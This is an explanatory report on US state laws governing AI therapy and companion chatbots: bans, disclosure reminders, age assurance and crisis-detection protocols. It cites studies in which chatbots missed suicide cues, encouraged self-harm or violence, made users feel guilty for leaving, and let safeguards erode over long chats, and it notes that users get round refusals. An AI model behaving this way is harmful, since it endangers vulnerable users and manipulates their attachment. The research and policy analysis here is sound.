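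The Senate passed the final version by 40 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 74 to 1, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 30, 2026. According to the summary of his veto message in Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), Newsom thought the restrictions were too broad and objected in particular to making licensed professionals directly approve routine screening determinations. He invited further work on a bill that would preserve professional judgment without all the requirements.

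The bill would have let AI give patients a standard screening questionnaire, score it and send the result to a professional. Without approval, however, AI could not have used the score to judge how urgently someone needed care or what kind they needed. The objection was therefore about how clinics decide who is seen and how soon. It has little to do with companies that market companion chatbots as therapy, so a narrower bill against those companies might meet less resistance.

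California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1979, which bars AI from independently performing functions that the law reserves for licensed professionals. Nonalgorithmic reports that AB 1979 also requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to protect clinicians' independent judgment and brings health care chatbots under the state's medical confidentiality law.

### What trials and tests have found

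The therapy bans in Illinois and Nevada apply to tested and untested chatbots alike, so the case for them depends partly on how AI therapy affects its users. The strongest early evidence of benefit comes from *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025), which tested a chatbot called Therabot. The researchers recruited 210 US adults who had marked symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot for four weeks and 104 to a waiting list, and measured symptoms after four and eight weeks.

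After eight weeks, the Therabot group had improved by an average of 7.9 points on a 27-point depression questionnaire, compared with 4.2 points for the waiting-list group. Symptoms of anxiety and eating disorders also fell more among Therabot users. Across the three conditions, the differences between the groups ranged from about 0.6 to 0.9 standard deviations, which is large for a psychological treatment.

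The trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, so it cannot show that Therabot works as well as a therapist. Such comparisons also tend to overstate a treatment's benefit, because people who are waiting get no attention and know it. The researchers screened out people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis, for whom a bad reply could be most dangerous. Staff contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns and intervened 13 times to correct inappropriate replies from Therabot, such as medical advice.

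Human therapists reduced anxiety more than a chatbot in a trial that compared the two. Spytska (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in psychotherapy*, randomly assigned 104 women with anxiety disorders in active war zones to daily support from a chatbot called Friend or to three hour-long therapy sessions a week. Anxiety scores fell by 30% to 35% with the chatbot and by 45% to 50% with therapists. Few patients get three sessions a week, so the trial compared the chatbot with unusually intensive therapy. It had no untreated group, and some of the improvement in both groups may have come with time.

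Chatbots can also support therapy that humans lead. Habicht and colleagues (2025) followed 244 patients in group therapy in England's National Health Service. Those who used a generative AI app for exercises between sessions attended more sessions and recovered more often than those who used ordinary worksheets. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so more motivated patients may have chosen the app. An Illinois therapist who assigned such an app would risk breaking the state's rule against direct therapeutic communication by AI, even if the therapist led the treatment in person.

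Much of the evidence of danger comes from tests of individual replies. Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) ran two such experiments in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (LLMs are large language models, which chatbots run on). In one, they gave models short descriptions of people with different conditions and asked questions from surveys of public stigma, such as how willing the model would be to work closely with the person. The models showed more stigma towards people with alcohol dependence or schizophrenia than towards people with depression.

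The team then sent models and commercial therapy bots messages that showed signs of delusions, suicidal thoughts, hallucinations, mania or obsessive-compulsive disorder. In one message, the user mentioned losing a job and then asked about tall bridges in New York. One therapy bot answered the question and missed the possible suicide risk. Human therapists replied appropriately 93% of the time, and the commercial bots less than 60%.

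Those figures describe products built on models from 2024 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to how a chatbot would respond in late 2026. Moore's team also deliberately chose difficult messages. But the Therabot trial screened out people with the symptoms in those messages, so its good average result is not evidence against the failures that Moore's team found. A legislator could accept both studies and conclude that a supervised chatbot can help people with moderate depression or anxiety, and that an unsupervised one needs separate testing on people in greater danger.

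### The argument over bans

The dispute over bans is about patients' safety, access to care and therapists' jobs, aside from the objection that a ban restricts free speech, which is for the courts to decide. In a release from Senator Padilla's office, Joy Alafia, who heads the California Association of Marriage and Family Therapists, warned that technology can "fail to recognize emotional cues, exacerbate psychotic episodes" or offer validation in place of real therapeutic guidance. Licensing adds protections that do not depend on the quality of any one reply, such as a duty of confidentiality and the threat of losing the licence.

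Critics can answer that the bans miss the products involved in the best-known deaths, Character.AI and ChatGPT. The bans probably cover neither product as it is ordinarily sold. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis *SB 903* (2026) refers to "tragic outcomes" involving companion chatbots that purported to give therapeutic advice. A title restriction or a companion chatbot law could address that conduct without banning products built for therapy. Supporters can reply that no single law has to cover every danger, and that a company offering treatment takes on more responsibility than one offering conversation.

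One argument against the bans is that they could reduce access to help for people who have no therapist. In KFF's poll, uninsured adults were about twice as likely as insured adults to have used AI for mental health advice. If a state bans a chatbot built for therapy, some of the chatbot's users may turn to a general-purpose one, which the therapy rules do not cover and which may never have been tested as a treatment. Padilla's own bill, as reproduced by GovBuddy, stated that AI has "the potential to expand clinical capacity".

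Supporters of bans reply that a shortage of therapists does not make a substitute safe. They can add that all these laws let therapists use AI for paperwork, which could free up time for patients. That would help people on waiting lists more than people who cannot afford therapy. The strength of the access argument depends on what people do when an app disappears from their state. They might find a therapist, switch to ChatGPT or go without help, and surveys of how many people use chatbots cannot show which. Comparing Illinois residents with people in neighbouring states, before and after August 2025, would be more informative.

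Critics also suspect that the laws protect therapists from cheaper competition. Becker's Behavioral Health's *California AI therapy bot ban heads to governor’s desk* lists the California Psychological Association among the backers of SB 903. The Illinois and Nevada bills had a lobbyist affiliated with the social workers' association. Therapists' interest in the outcome does not make the safety argument wrong, and they are among the people best placed to recognise bad therapy. Some of their concerns about work are also concerns about patients. For example, an employer that insists on an unreliable screening tool creates a problem for both the clinician who has to use it and the patient it misjudges.

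If an AI treatment proved as effective as a therapist and cost less, banning it would protect therapists' jobs at patients' expense. Exempting proven products from the ban would reduce that risk. Vermont has come closest to this by exempting cleared software, although a professional must still prescribe or recommend it to the patient.

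## Disclosure, reminders and extra rules for minors

All 12 companion chatbot laws that Tobey and colleagues compared require operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI system. The laws differ on when the notice must appear and how often operators must repeat it, and most add duties when the user is under 18. Utah has separate rules for mental health chatbots.

### When the notice must appear

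New York requires companion chatbots to notify users, aloud or in writing, that they are not communicating with a human. The notice must be given at the beginning of any interaction and at least every three hours while the interaction continues. The opening notice "need not exceed once per day", according to the statute's text in Counsel Stack's *New York § 1702* (2026). Adults and children get the same notices.

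From January 1, 2027, Washington will require reminders at the same three-hour interval, but without New York's daily limit on opening notices. The interval falls to one hour if the operator knows that the user is a minor or if the chatbot is directed to minors. Washington will also require operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human, including when a user asks whether it is. Several other states have a similar rule, but only for minors.

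California's SB 243 has a weaker rule for adults, requiring operators to notify them only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. Operators must always give a disclosure to users they know are minors. By default, they must also remind these users at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human, according to AGORA's *California SB-243*. Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) explains that Oregon's law will follow much the same pattern.

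California's break reminder requirement for minors may soon lapse for six months. SB 1119, which Governor Newsom signed on September 10, 2026, replaces SB 243's special duties towards known minors with a much longer list. The new protections start on July 1, 2027, but the enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), sets no date for deleting the old duties. Most California laws take effect on the January 1 after the governor signs them, so the state's companion chatbot laws appear to require no break reminders for minors from January to June 2027. The new law then requires a notice "reinforced periodically during extended interactions" but gives no interval. An operator that keeps its three-hour reminder running would avoid removing the feature in January and rebuilding it in July.

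Utah requires a mental health chatbot to disclose that it is AI before a user first accesses its features, at the start of an interaction if the user has not opened it in the previous seven days, and whenever the user asks. The rule does not require reminders during a long conversation.

### Counting notices in a long conversation

If a user talks to a chatbot without a break from 9:00 to 15:30, a three-hour rule requires three notices, at 9:00, 12:00 and 15:00. An hourly rule requires seven, one on each hour from 9:00 to 15:00. In general, the number of notices is the length of the conversation divided by the interval, rounded down, plus one for the opening notice.

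| Law and user | Notices in six and a half hours |
|---|---|
| New York, any user | 3 |
| Washington, adult (from January 1, 2027) | 3 |
| Washington, known minor (from January 1, 2027) | 7 |
| California, adult | 1 if a reasonable person would be misled, otherwise 0 |
| California, known minor (SB 243) | 3 |
| Utah, mental health chatbot | 1 on first use or after seven days away, otherwise 0, plus one whenever the user asks |

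The New York figure assumes that the user has not already seen an opening notice that day.

Most conversations include breaks, but neither New York nor Washington defines when one interaction ends and another begins. Suppose a user chats for two hours, stops for a 40-minute lunch, then chats for two more hours. If lunch ended the interaction, a New York operator owes only the first opening notice, because the state requires no more than one opening notice a day and neither session reaches the three hours that would require a reminder. A Washington operator would owe an opening notice for each session. If lunch did not end the interaction, both operators owe a second notice at the three-hour mark. That notice is due 20 minutes after lunch if the break counts toward the three hours, or an hour after lunch if only time spent chatting counts.

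An operator could exploit this gap by treating every five-minute pause as the end of an interaction. The three-hour count would restart after each pause, so many New York users would never see a reminder after the first notice of the day. A regulator would probably reject this reading because it would leave the three-hour rule with almost no effect.

A safer design satisfies every plausible reading. It shows the notice each time the user opens the app after a break, and again whenever three hours of clock time have passed since the last one. For known minors in Washington it uses one hour. The cost is a few more notices than the law strictly requires. To run this design and Utah's rule together, the software has to store:

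- the time when the user last saw a notice
- the time of the user's last activity, which shows whether a break has occurred and whether seven days have passed
- whether the user has ever seen the first-use disclosure
- the state the user is in
- whether the operator knows or estimates that the user is a minor, and since when

These records should be tied to the account rather than the device, so that switching from a phone to a laptop mid-conversation doesn't reset the clock. The software also has to recalculate when notices are due if a record changes. If a Washington user reveals after 100 minutes that she is 14, the hourly notice is 40 minutes late, and the operator should show it immediately.

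Ordinary software should track elapsed time, because a language model can't do so reliably. Utah's disclosure on request depends instead on what the user writes, so the model or a classifier has to recognise, for example, that "are you a bot?" and "is anyone actually there?" are the same question.

### How Utah permits mental health chatbots

Utah also prohibits suppliers from selling a Utah user's health information or messages, or sharing them with third parties. However, a supplier may release health information to a health care provider if the user consents, or to the user's health plan if the user requests it. It may also share health information with a contractor when the chatbot needs this to function, provided that both companies follow the federal health privacy rules as if those rules applied to them.

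The contractor exception matters to any start-up that rents its model, because it must send every message to the model's developer. Read literally, the exception covers only health information, while the ban covers everything the user types, so the start-up could pass on a message about panic attacks but not one about football. The legislature is very unlikely to have intended this, and the statute's definition of health information covers much of what people tell such a chatbot.

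The advertising rules forbid the supplier from using a person's messages to decide whether to show an advertisement, which product to advertise or how to present it. A user who mentions insomnia should not then see an advertisement for sleeping pills. The chatbot may still recommend a particular therapist, and it may promote products in conversation if it labels the advertisement and discloses any sponsorship. The supplier may also use a person's messages to decide when to advertise the chatbot itself.

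Utah gives suppliers a reason to go further than these rules by offering an affirmative defence, which defeats a claim if the defendant proves certain facts, even when the accusation is otherwise true. Counsel Stack's *Utah § 58-60-118* sets out this defence for suppliers accused of unlawful or unprofessional conduct under the state's licensing law, including practising without a licence. The supplier must have filed a written safety policy with the state, paid any fee and been following the policy at the time of the alleged violation. It must also keep records of the underlying models, the training data and its handling of users' information.

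The policy must describe how the supplier involves licensed therapists in developing and reviewing the chatbot, responds in real time to an acute risk of physical harm, and puts users' safety ahead of engagement and profit. It must also describe testing, before release and regularly afterwards, to ensure that the chatbot's output poses "no greater risk" than therapy with a licensed professional. Even the Therabot trial would not meet this demanding standard on its own, because it compared its chatbot with a waiting list, not with therapy.

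Filing is voluntary, and the defence does not cover breaches of the disclosure, data or advertising rules, so a supplier with an excellent safety policy can still face a penalty for selling users' messages. Unlike Illinois, Utah gives developers a defined way to show the state how they keep a therapy product safe.

### What chatbots may not do with minors

Washington's rules for minors are typical of the first companion laws. Operators must take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit content and suggestive dialogue, and to prevent what the statute calls manipulative engagement techniques. Its eight examples include:

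- prompting the user to return for emotional support
- building a romantic bond
- encouraging a minor to keep things from parents
- discouraging breaks
- asking for purchases framed as necessary to keep the relationship going

Another example is simulating loneliness or guilt when the user wants to leave. Oregon has a similar ban and also forbids operators from giving rewards or affirmations designed to maximise the time a minor spends with the chatbot.

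The rule about leaving addresses behaviour that users have described. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) cites users of Replika, a companion app, who felt guilt and shame about deleting or neglecting a companion. In some reports, the companions said they were hurt or afraid. The paper uses these examples to support hypotheses about harm, so they do not show how often it happens or how it affects teenagers.

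#### California's SB 1119

From July 2027, SB 1119, also called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, requires a child's account to start with push notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations turned off. By default, it also limits a child to one hour per session and two hours a day across all of an operator's companion chatbots. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. The six-and-a-half-hour conversation above would stop after the first hour unless a parent had lifted the limit.

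The memory rule has exceptions. Chatbots may keep information needed for a child's safety. Users aged 16 and 17 may store conversations to continue later, as long as the operator does not use those conversations to build a lasting profile. Memory can also be on by default for this age group if the operator has controls that stop it from weakening the safety measures.

Operators must also take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of behaviour. Several match Washington's list, but others relate more directly to mental health, such as encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, discouraging the child from telling a professional or suitable adult about a safety concern, or attempting to diagnose or treat the child. The restriction on diagnosis and treatment exempts a chatbot designed for that purpose if it is subject to federal medical device regulation and health privacy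 law. California therefore restricts AI therapy for children even though it does not ban it for adults.

OpenAI, which Raine's parents are suing, supported the bill, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). Larger operators will also need independent child safety audits, with the first due by 2029 for existing products.

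#### New York's unsafe features

New York chose categorical bans in a law that lists 12 "unsafe AI companion features". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law's text, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), covers any generative AI system that holds an ongoing, adaptive conversation, not just companion apps. Systems for customer service, research or technical assistance are exempt only if they cannot respond on other topics, so general-purpose chatbots are almost certainly covered.

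Some of the 12 features are plainly harmful, such as promoting suicide or telling a child to keep conversations secret. Others are part of how chatbots normally talk. The law bars replies framed as the chatbot's personal opinion, even if the user asks for it. It also bars flattery, unprompted questions about the user's emotions, and replies implying a personal or professional relationship with the user. If a 15-year-old asks which of two opening sentences is better, "I prefer the second" might break the law, while "the second is clearer" probably would not. A chatbot that plays Abraham Lincoln in a history lesson might also break it, because the ban on seeming human extends to fictional and real characters.

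Justine Gluck, who helps maintain the Future of Privacy Forum's tracker, told the Associated Press that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The attorney general can issue regulations to clarify this, but operators have only about two months between signing and the effective date.

A chatbot may not use information about a minor's health or personal life that it acquired more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session, which could make children less safe. If a teenager wrote about self-harm on Monday night, the chatbot may have to respond to an ambiguous message on Tuesday without using that information. California's memory rule has an exception for information needed to keep a child safe, but New York's text does not. The ban does protect children's privacy, and it makes the chatbot less able to act like a close friend.

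#### Connecticut's foreseeability test

Tobey and colleagues report that Connecticut's law will forbid offering a companion chatbot to a minor if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot "is capable of" specified harmful interactions, including offering mental health services, with narrow exceptions. California's legislature passed a bill with a similar test, AB 1064, in 2025, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) describes AB 1064 as a companion to SB 243.

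The difference between Connecticut's law and Washington's matters when safeguards fail. An operator might train its model to refuse romantic role-play with minors and test it thoroughly, yet a determined teenager could still get round the refusals. In Washington the operator can argue that its measures were reasonable, but a Connecticut prosecutor can argue that the failure was foreseeable however hard the operator tried, because everyone in the industry knows users get round such refusals. If courts accept the prosecutor's argument, the safest course for a general-purpose chatbot may be to exclude minors. The two states' tests would differ much less if courts instead judged what the chatbot can do with its safeguards in place.

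### Knowing a user's age or having to estimate it

SB 243 includes duties that apply only when the operator "knows" that a user is a minor, which gives operators a reason not to ask users their age. The law firm Epstein Becker Green points out that SB 243 does not specify how an operator should establish age. Washington reduces this problem by also covering chatbots directed to minors, and Oregon does so by covering users whom the operator has reason to believe are minors.

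It is also unclear what counts as knowledge of a user's age when only software reads the messages. A user may tell a chatbot that they are in ninth grade without any employee seeing the message. The operator could argue that no person knew, but that argument is weaker if it already uses classifiers to infer users' interests or ages for other purposes.

Newer laws require operators to assess users' ages. Colorado and Georgia require "commercially reasonable" methods of estimating age, though Georgia's duty is proportionate to the risk that users can reach features that may generate sexually explicit content. California and New York go further, in different ways.

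| State | What the operator must do about age |
|---|---|
| Washington | Protect users it knows are minors, and all users of chatbots directed to minors |
| Oregon | Protect users it knows or has reason to believe are minors |
| Colorado | Use commercially reasonable methods to estimate age |
| California, under SB 1119 | Determine age, mainly from a signal sent by the device or app store, or treat everyone as a child |
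| New York, under the October 2026 law | Withhold the listed features until a permitted method indicates that the user is an adult |

California's age signal comes from a separate law, the Digital Age Assurance Act, under which operating systems and app stores send apps the user's age bracket. The operator does not have to collect identity documents, which is why the bill's sponsors, in the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, call the signal privacy-protective. But the signal describes the account, so a child using a parent's tablet may be classed as an adult. An operator that prefers not to determine age can give every user the children's protections, but it may then lift the limits on time, memory and notifications only for people it actually knows to be adults.

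New York requires age assurance, meaning any method of establishing or estimating a user's age. A user's word is enough to show that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult. Operators must offer more than one method, and at least one must either work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the operator. They must delete the data immediately after the check unless another law requires them to keep it. An adult who refuses every check gets the children's version, in which the chatbot gives no opinions and doesn't remember personal matters between sessions.

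Any such check can pass a minor as an adult or treat an adult as a minor. Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 users in New York, 10,000 of them minors, and its check correctly classifies 95% of each group. It would pass 500 minors as adults and restrict 4,500 adults. Almost a third of the 14,000 people it labelled minors would be adults, because adults greatly outnumber minors. The operator could move the threshold to catch more of the 500 minors, but this would restrict more adults.

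Errors are also likely to cluster around the legal age cutoff. A system that estimates age from a person's face or writing can tell a 10-year-old from a 40-year-old far more easily than a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old. An average error of two or three years would matter far more at 17 than at 40. Operators comparing vendors can therefore learn little about how well a check works for older teenagers from a single accuracy figure for all ages, and should ask for error rates at 16, 17, 18 and 19.

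Neither New York's statute nor California's sets a maximum error rate. New York's requires a method that reasonably guards against circumvention, and the state's attorney general may make more precise rules. An honest mistake appears to be lawful in New York. An operator meets both conditions for providing the restricted features if it used a permitted method, concluded that the user was an adult and had no actual knowledge otherwise.

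### Whether reminders help

A notice that a chatbot is an AI corrects a false belief only for users who think they are talking to a person. That may be a real risk with a voice product or a persuasive character. Most people who download a companion app presumably know it is an AI, and lawmakers wanted the notice to affect them in a different way. New York assemblymember Alex Bores accepted that users know the chatbot is an AI but said they start to treat it as human anyway. He argued that a reminder interrupts the process of becoming attached, according to BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025).

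One account quoted by Knox and colleagues gives a reason to doubt this. A Replika user wrote on Reddit, "I know this is an AI, a program, a machine", but still worried about what would happen to the companion if they could no longer talk to it. This suggests that attachment does not depend on a mistake about what the chatbot is. A single post proves little, though, and a notice in the middle of a conversation might affect people differently from background knowledge.

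Reminders might also hurt the people they are meant to protect. An isolated person may turn to a chatbot because nobody else is available. A reminder that no human is there could make them feel lonelier, or ashamed of having confided in a machine, without giving them anyone else to talk to. The risk is greatest if the reminder interrupts them while they are describing their distress. Supporters can reply that isolated users are also the most likely to withdraw from people and rely more on the chatbot, so an interruption may be worth some discomfort.

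The three-hour interval between reminders limits both their benefit and their harm. Someone who talks to a companion for two hours and 50 minutes every evening spends almost 20 hours a week with it but never gets a repeat reminder. California's two-hour daily limit would affect that user if they were under 18, but New York's reminder would not.

A randomised trial could test these arguments. Researchers could assign consenting adults to see no reminders, one every three hours or one every hour, then compare their loneliness, time with the chatbot and contact with other people over several months. They would need to report results separately for people who were isolated at the start, because a small average benefit could hide harm to that group. The trial could also test different wording, such as adding a suggestion to call a friend. New York's notice must say that the user is not communicating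 with a human, but the rule does not prohibit operators from adding to it.

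## Crisis protocols and how well detection works

All 12 companion chatbot laws that Tobey and colleagues compared require a crisis protocol, a procedure for detecting signs of suicide or self-harm in a conversation and referring the user to help. Several also require operators to keep the chatbot from encouraging self-harm. These duties protect adults as well as minors. In most of the 12 states, operators break the law by offering a chatbot without a protocol, even if no user ever mentions suicide.

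| State | What the protocol covers | Standard for detection | Limits on what the chatbot may generate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Suicide and self-harm | Reasonable efforts | None in this part of the law |
| California | Suicide and self-harm | Evidence-based methods | No suicide or self-harm content |
| Hawaii | Suicide and self-harm | Evidence-based methods | No encouragement to seriously injure others |
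| Oregon (from January 1, 2027) | Suicide and self-harm | Evidence-based methods | No content that encourages suicide or self-harm |
| Washington (from January 1, 2027) | Suicide, self-harm and eating disorders | Reasonable methods | No content that encourages self-harm or describes how to do it |

States differ on what the referral must include. New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) allows a chatbot to refer the user to the 988 lifeline, a crisis text line or another appropriate service. Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires contact information and a hyperlink for 988. If the operator identifies the user as under 25, the chatbot may instead offer a youthline, an accredited service through which young people support their peers. A reply that only suggests calling a crisis line might satisfy New York's law but not Oregon's, while one that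 shows the 988 number and link satisfies both.

The limits on content differ more. Washington's rule goes further than Oregon's because it covers describing self-harm as well as encouraging it. If a novelist asks for a realistic self-injury scene, the reply might describe how to self-injure without encouraging it. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires a protocol for "preventing the production of suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content", which a cautious operator could read as covering almost any discussion of suicide.

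### Triggers other than suicide

The Washington State Legislature treats eating disorders as a form of self-harm, but a detector trained on suicidal statements would often miss them. A request for a strict diet looks like an ordinary fitness question unless the detector also processes the user's earlier messages about their body. A suicide hotline may be the wrong referral for such a user. The law calls for "appropriate crisis resources", so an operator may need a second set of contacts.

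According to Tobey and colleagues, several laws extend their protocols to severe emotional crises or violence towards others. Hawaii's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* (2026), in force since the governor signed it on July 14, 2026, requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from encouraging a user to cause someone serious bodily injury. It does not require them to detect violent thoughts or refer the user anywhere. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop a companion from passing as human while a user is seeking or receiving crisis help.

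Clinicians use "suicidal ideation" for any thinking about suicide, from a passing wish to be dead to a detailed plan. None of the five statutes sets a minimum severity, so even a passing wish should lead to a referral.

### What counts as an evidence-based method

California, Hawaii and Oregon require "evidence-based methods" but do not define them. Colorado has come closest to a definition. Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft that the state attorney general's office published in August 2026, defines an evidence-based method as one that researchers have validated and tested for reliability, validity, sensitivity and specificity. Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a hearing for October 26, and the draft rules would take effect on January 1, 2027.

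The draft's examples come from clinics. The Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale is a graded series of questions, from whether the person has wished to be dead to whether they have a plan and intend to act on it. Item 9 of the Patient Health Questionnaire asks how often, over the past two weeks, the person has had thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. The Ask Suicide-Screening Questions are a short list hospitals use with patients.

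All three depend on a person answering direct questions, but a safety classifier analyzes whatever the user writes. Evidence that a questionnaire works in a hospital does not show that a classifier works on chat messages. An operator could have the chatbot ask the questions once a message raises concern, although a user may answer a companion character differently than they would a nurse. The operator could also compare the classifier's labels with clinicians' judgments of the same conversations. Colorado's list of examples is open-ended, so a classifier that did well in such a comparison could qualify.

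New York and Washington require only reasonable efforts or methods. That standard is likely to rise as technology improves. A filter that searches for the word "suicide" would be hard to defend now that operators can cheaply run models that read whole conversations.

### When the user persists

Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require operators to do more if one referral is not enough. Oregon operators must use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide how the chatbot provides "additional intervention" for a user who continues to express suicidal or self-harm thoughts after a referral. The statute does not describe the intervention. A chatbot might ask directly whether the user is safe, help them choose a friend to call, or connect them to a staff member.

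The Colorado General Assembly amended its bill to add "escalation procedures for repeated or severe crisis indicators", and Tobey and colleagues report a similar rule in Georgia. Colorado's draft rules treat signs of risk as repeated if they recur throughout a user's interactions with the service, and as severe if an evidence-based method shows heightened risk. A single message that reveals a plan could therefore require immediate escalation.

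An operator has to keep some record of earlier signs to recognise a repeated one. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* says that detecting suicidal ideation may involve monitoring conversations and retaining sensitive mental health information, which could conflict with privacy obligations. An operator could reduce the conflict by storing only the date and level of each alert, without the words that caused it. Even that may not be allowed for a minor in New York, where the October 2026 law restricts the use of personal information from earlier sessions.

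Colorado's draft would also require the referral, like the act's other mandatory communications, to be in plain language, readable on a small screen and accessible to people with disabilities. It would have to be in the language the operator ordinarily uses with that user, so a chatbot that talks to someone in Spanish and then shows a crisis notice in English would probably not comply.

### How a message leads to a referral

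A detector usually gives each message a score, and the operator decides how high the score must be to trigger a response. For example, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, built a research tool in which a language model read each message in a set of chat logs along with the three messages before it. The model scored from 0 to 10 how well the message fitted a description, such as expressing suicidal thoughts. The team counted a score of seven or more as a match for most categories, but raised the threshold to nine for categories about harm to reduce false matches.

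In a live product, the software then has to choose a response. An operator can set several thresholds so that the software asks how the user is at a moderate score, adds the 988 notice at a higher one, and alerts a human reviewer at the highest.

What a classifier can detect depends on how much of the conversation it reads. "I can't do this any more" may be about homework or about staying alive, and the three messages before it often make clear which. But a classifier that reads only those messages will miss a suicide attempt the user mentioned an hour earlier. Reading the whole conversation would help, but it costs the operator more for every message from every user.

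Some messages are ambiguous even in context. Moore and colleagues warn that people use many euphemisms for suicide, and they revised their tool repeatedly to help it distinguish role-play from sincere statements. Across all 28 categories, including delusions and flattery, the researchers themselves agreed only moderately to substantially on the labels, and the model matched their majority label 77.9% of the time. An operator that tests its classifier against human labels therefore needs several people to label each message.

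### Why most alerts can be wrong

Even a good detector raises many false alarms when it looks for something rare. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations containing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, a service with one million weekly users would have about 1,500 users with such conversations each week.

Suppose the service's detector has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning it flags 95% of those 1,500 people, and a specificity of 99%, meaning it correctly ignores 99% of everyone else. These rates are hypothetical. The detector would find 1,425 of the 1,500 and miss 75. It would also flag 1% of the other 998,500 users, or 9,985 people. Only about one in eight of the 11,410 people flagged would have shown explicit signs of planning.

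As with age checks, changing the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. The rates below are also illustrative.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | People found | People missed | Others flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 99.9% | 1,200 | 300 | about 1,000 | 55% |
| Middle | 95% | 99% | 1,425 | 75 | 9,985 | 12% |
| Low | 99% | 95% | 1,485 | 15 | 49,925 | 3% |

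Moving from the middle threshold to the low one finds 60 more people who were planning suicide, but also flags almost 40,000 more who were not. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to the people flagged. Most of them could ignore an unneeded hotline notice, but a police visit could frighten or endanger them. An operator can therefore use a low threshold for the notice and a much higher one for anything intrusive.

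OpenAI's figure counts explicit signs of planning or intent, while the state laws cover any suicidal ideation. Some of the other 9,985 flags would therefore be correct, because they would involve a passing wish to be dead, for which the law also requires a referral. The 0.15% depends on how well OpenAI recognises signs of planning or intent, so the true share may be higher or lower.

The arithmetic is per person per week, but a classifier usually judges individual messages. If a user sends *n* harmless messages and the classifier correctly ignores each with probability *s*, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − *s*ⁿ, assuming independent errors. A classifier that is right about 99.99% of harmless messages would falsely flag about 1% of people who send 100 messages a week and almost 10% of those who send 1,000. Heavy users of companion apps will therefore see more unneeded notices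 than occasional users, and an operator that quotes a vendor's accuracy figure needs to know whether it applies to messages or to people.

Real alerts can be correct much more often than one time in eight. Two members of Moore's team checked all 81 messages that their tool had flagged as suicidal and confirmed 69, or 85%. The strict threshold of nine helped, as did using logs from people who had reported psychological harm, some of them in serious distress. The team checked only flagged messages, so the 85% doesn't measure how many suicidal messages the tool missed. The tool did worse on violent thoughts, where the team confirmed 82 of 133 flags, or 62%. States that extend crisis protocols to violence may therefore be asking for something harder to detect.

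### How chatbots reply to people at risk

Even when a chatbot gives a referral, the rest of its reply can help or harm. In *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* (2025), McBain and colleagues tested chatbots' replies to single questions. Thirteen clinical experts sorted 30 questions about suicide into five levels of risk, from very low to very high. The researchers then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times each, for 9,000 replies in total, and recorded whether the chatbot answered directly or instead declined or suggested a hotline.

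The three chatbots handled the extremes of risk well. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk questions, and none of the three directly answered any of the very-high-risk ones. But they did not meaningfully distinguish between the intermediate risk levels. This matters for Colorado's escalation rule, which depends on distinguishing heightened from lower risk. The test used 2025 models and isolated questions, so its results are weak evidence of how a current model would respond to someone it had been talking to for weeks.

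Between September 2025 and January 2026, Moore and colleagues collected chat logs from 19 people who reported, either directly or through a support group, that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. When users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the chatbots acknowledged their feelings in 66.2% of cases, discouraged self-harm or referred them to outside help in only 56.4%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%.

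The replies to violent thoughts were worse. The chatbots discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases. They encouraged it in a third of cases according to the paper's introduction and chart, although one passage gives 17%.

These rates do not describe ordinary use, because the team looked for people whom chatbots had harmed. The percentages are also imprecise, since they come from 69 suicidal messages sent by so few users. About 81% of the conversations were with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and 12% were with GPT-5, so the results are a poor guide to products in late 2026. Still, the failures the laws address have happened outside laboratory tests. The models in these logs often did not make the referral, so an operator should not rely on the model alone to do it.

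The researchers suggest that safeguards against romance and claims of sentience may weaken as a conversation goes on. In the same logs, after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. But the data cannot show whether romance keeps people talking or whether people who talk for longer are more inclined to romance.

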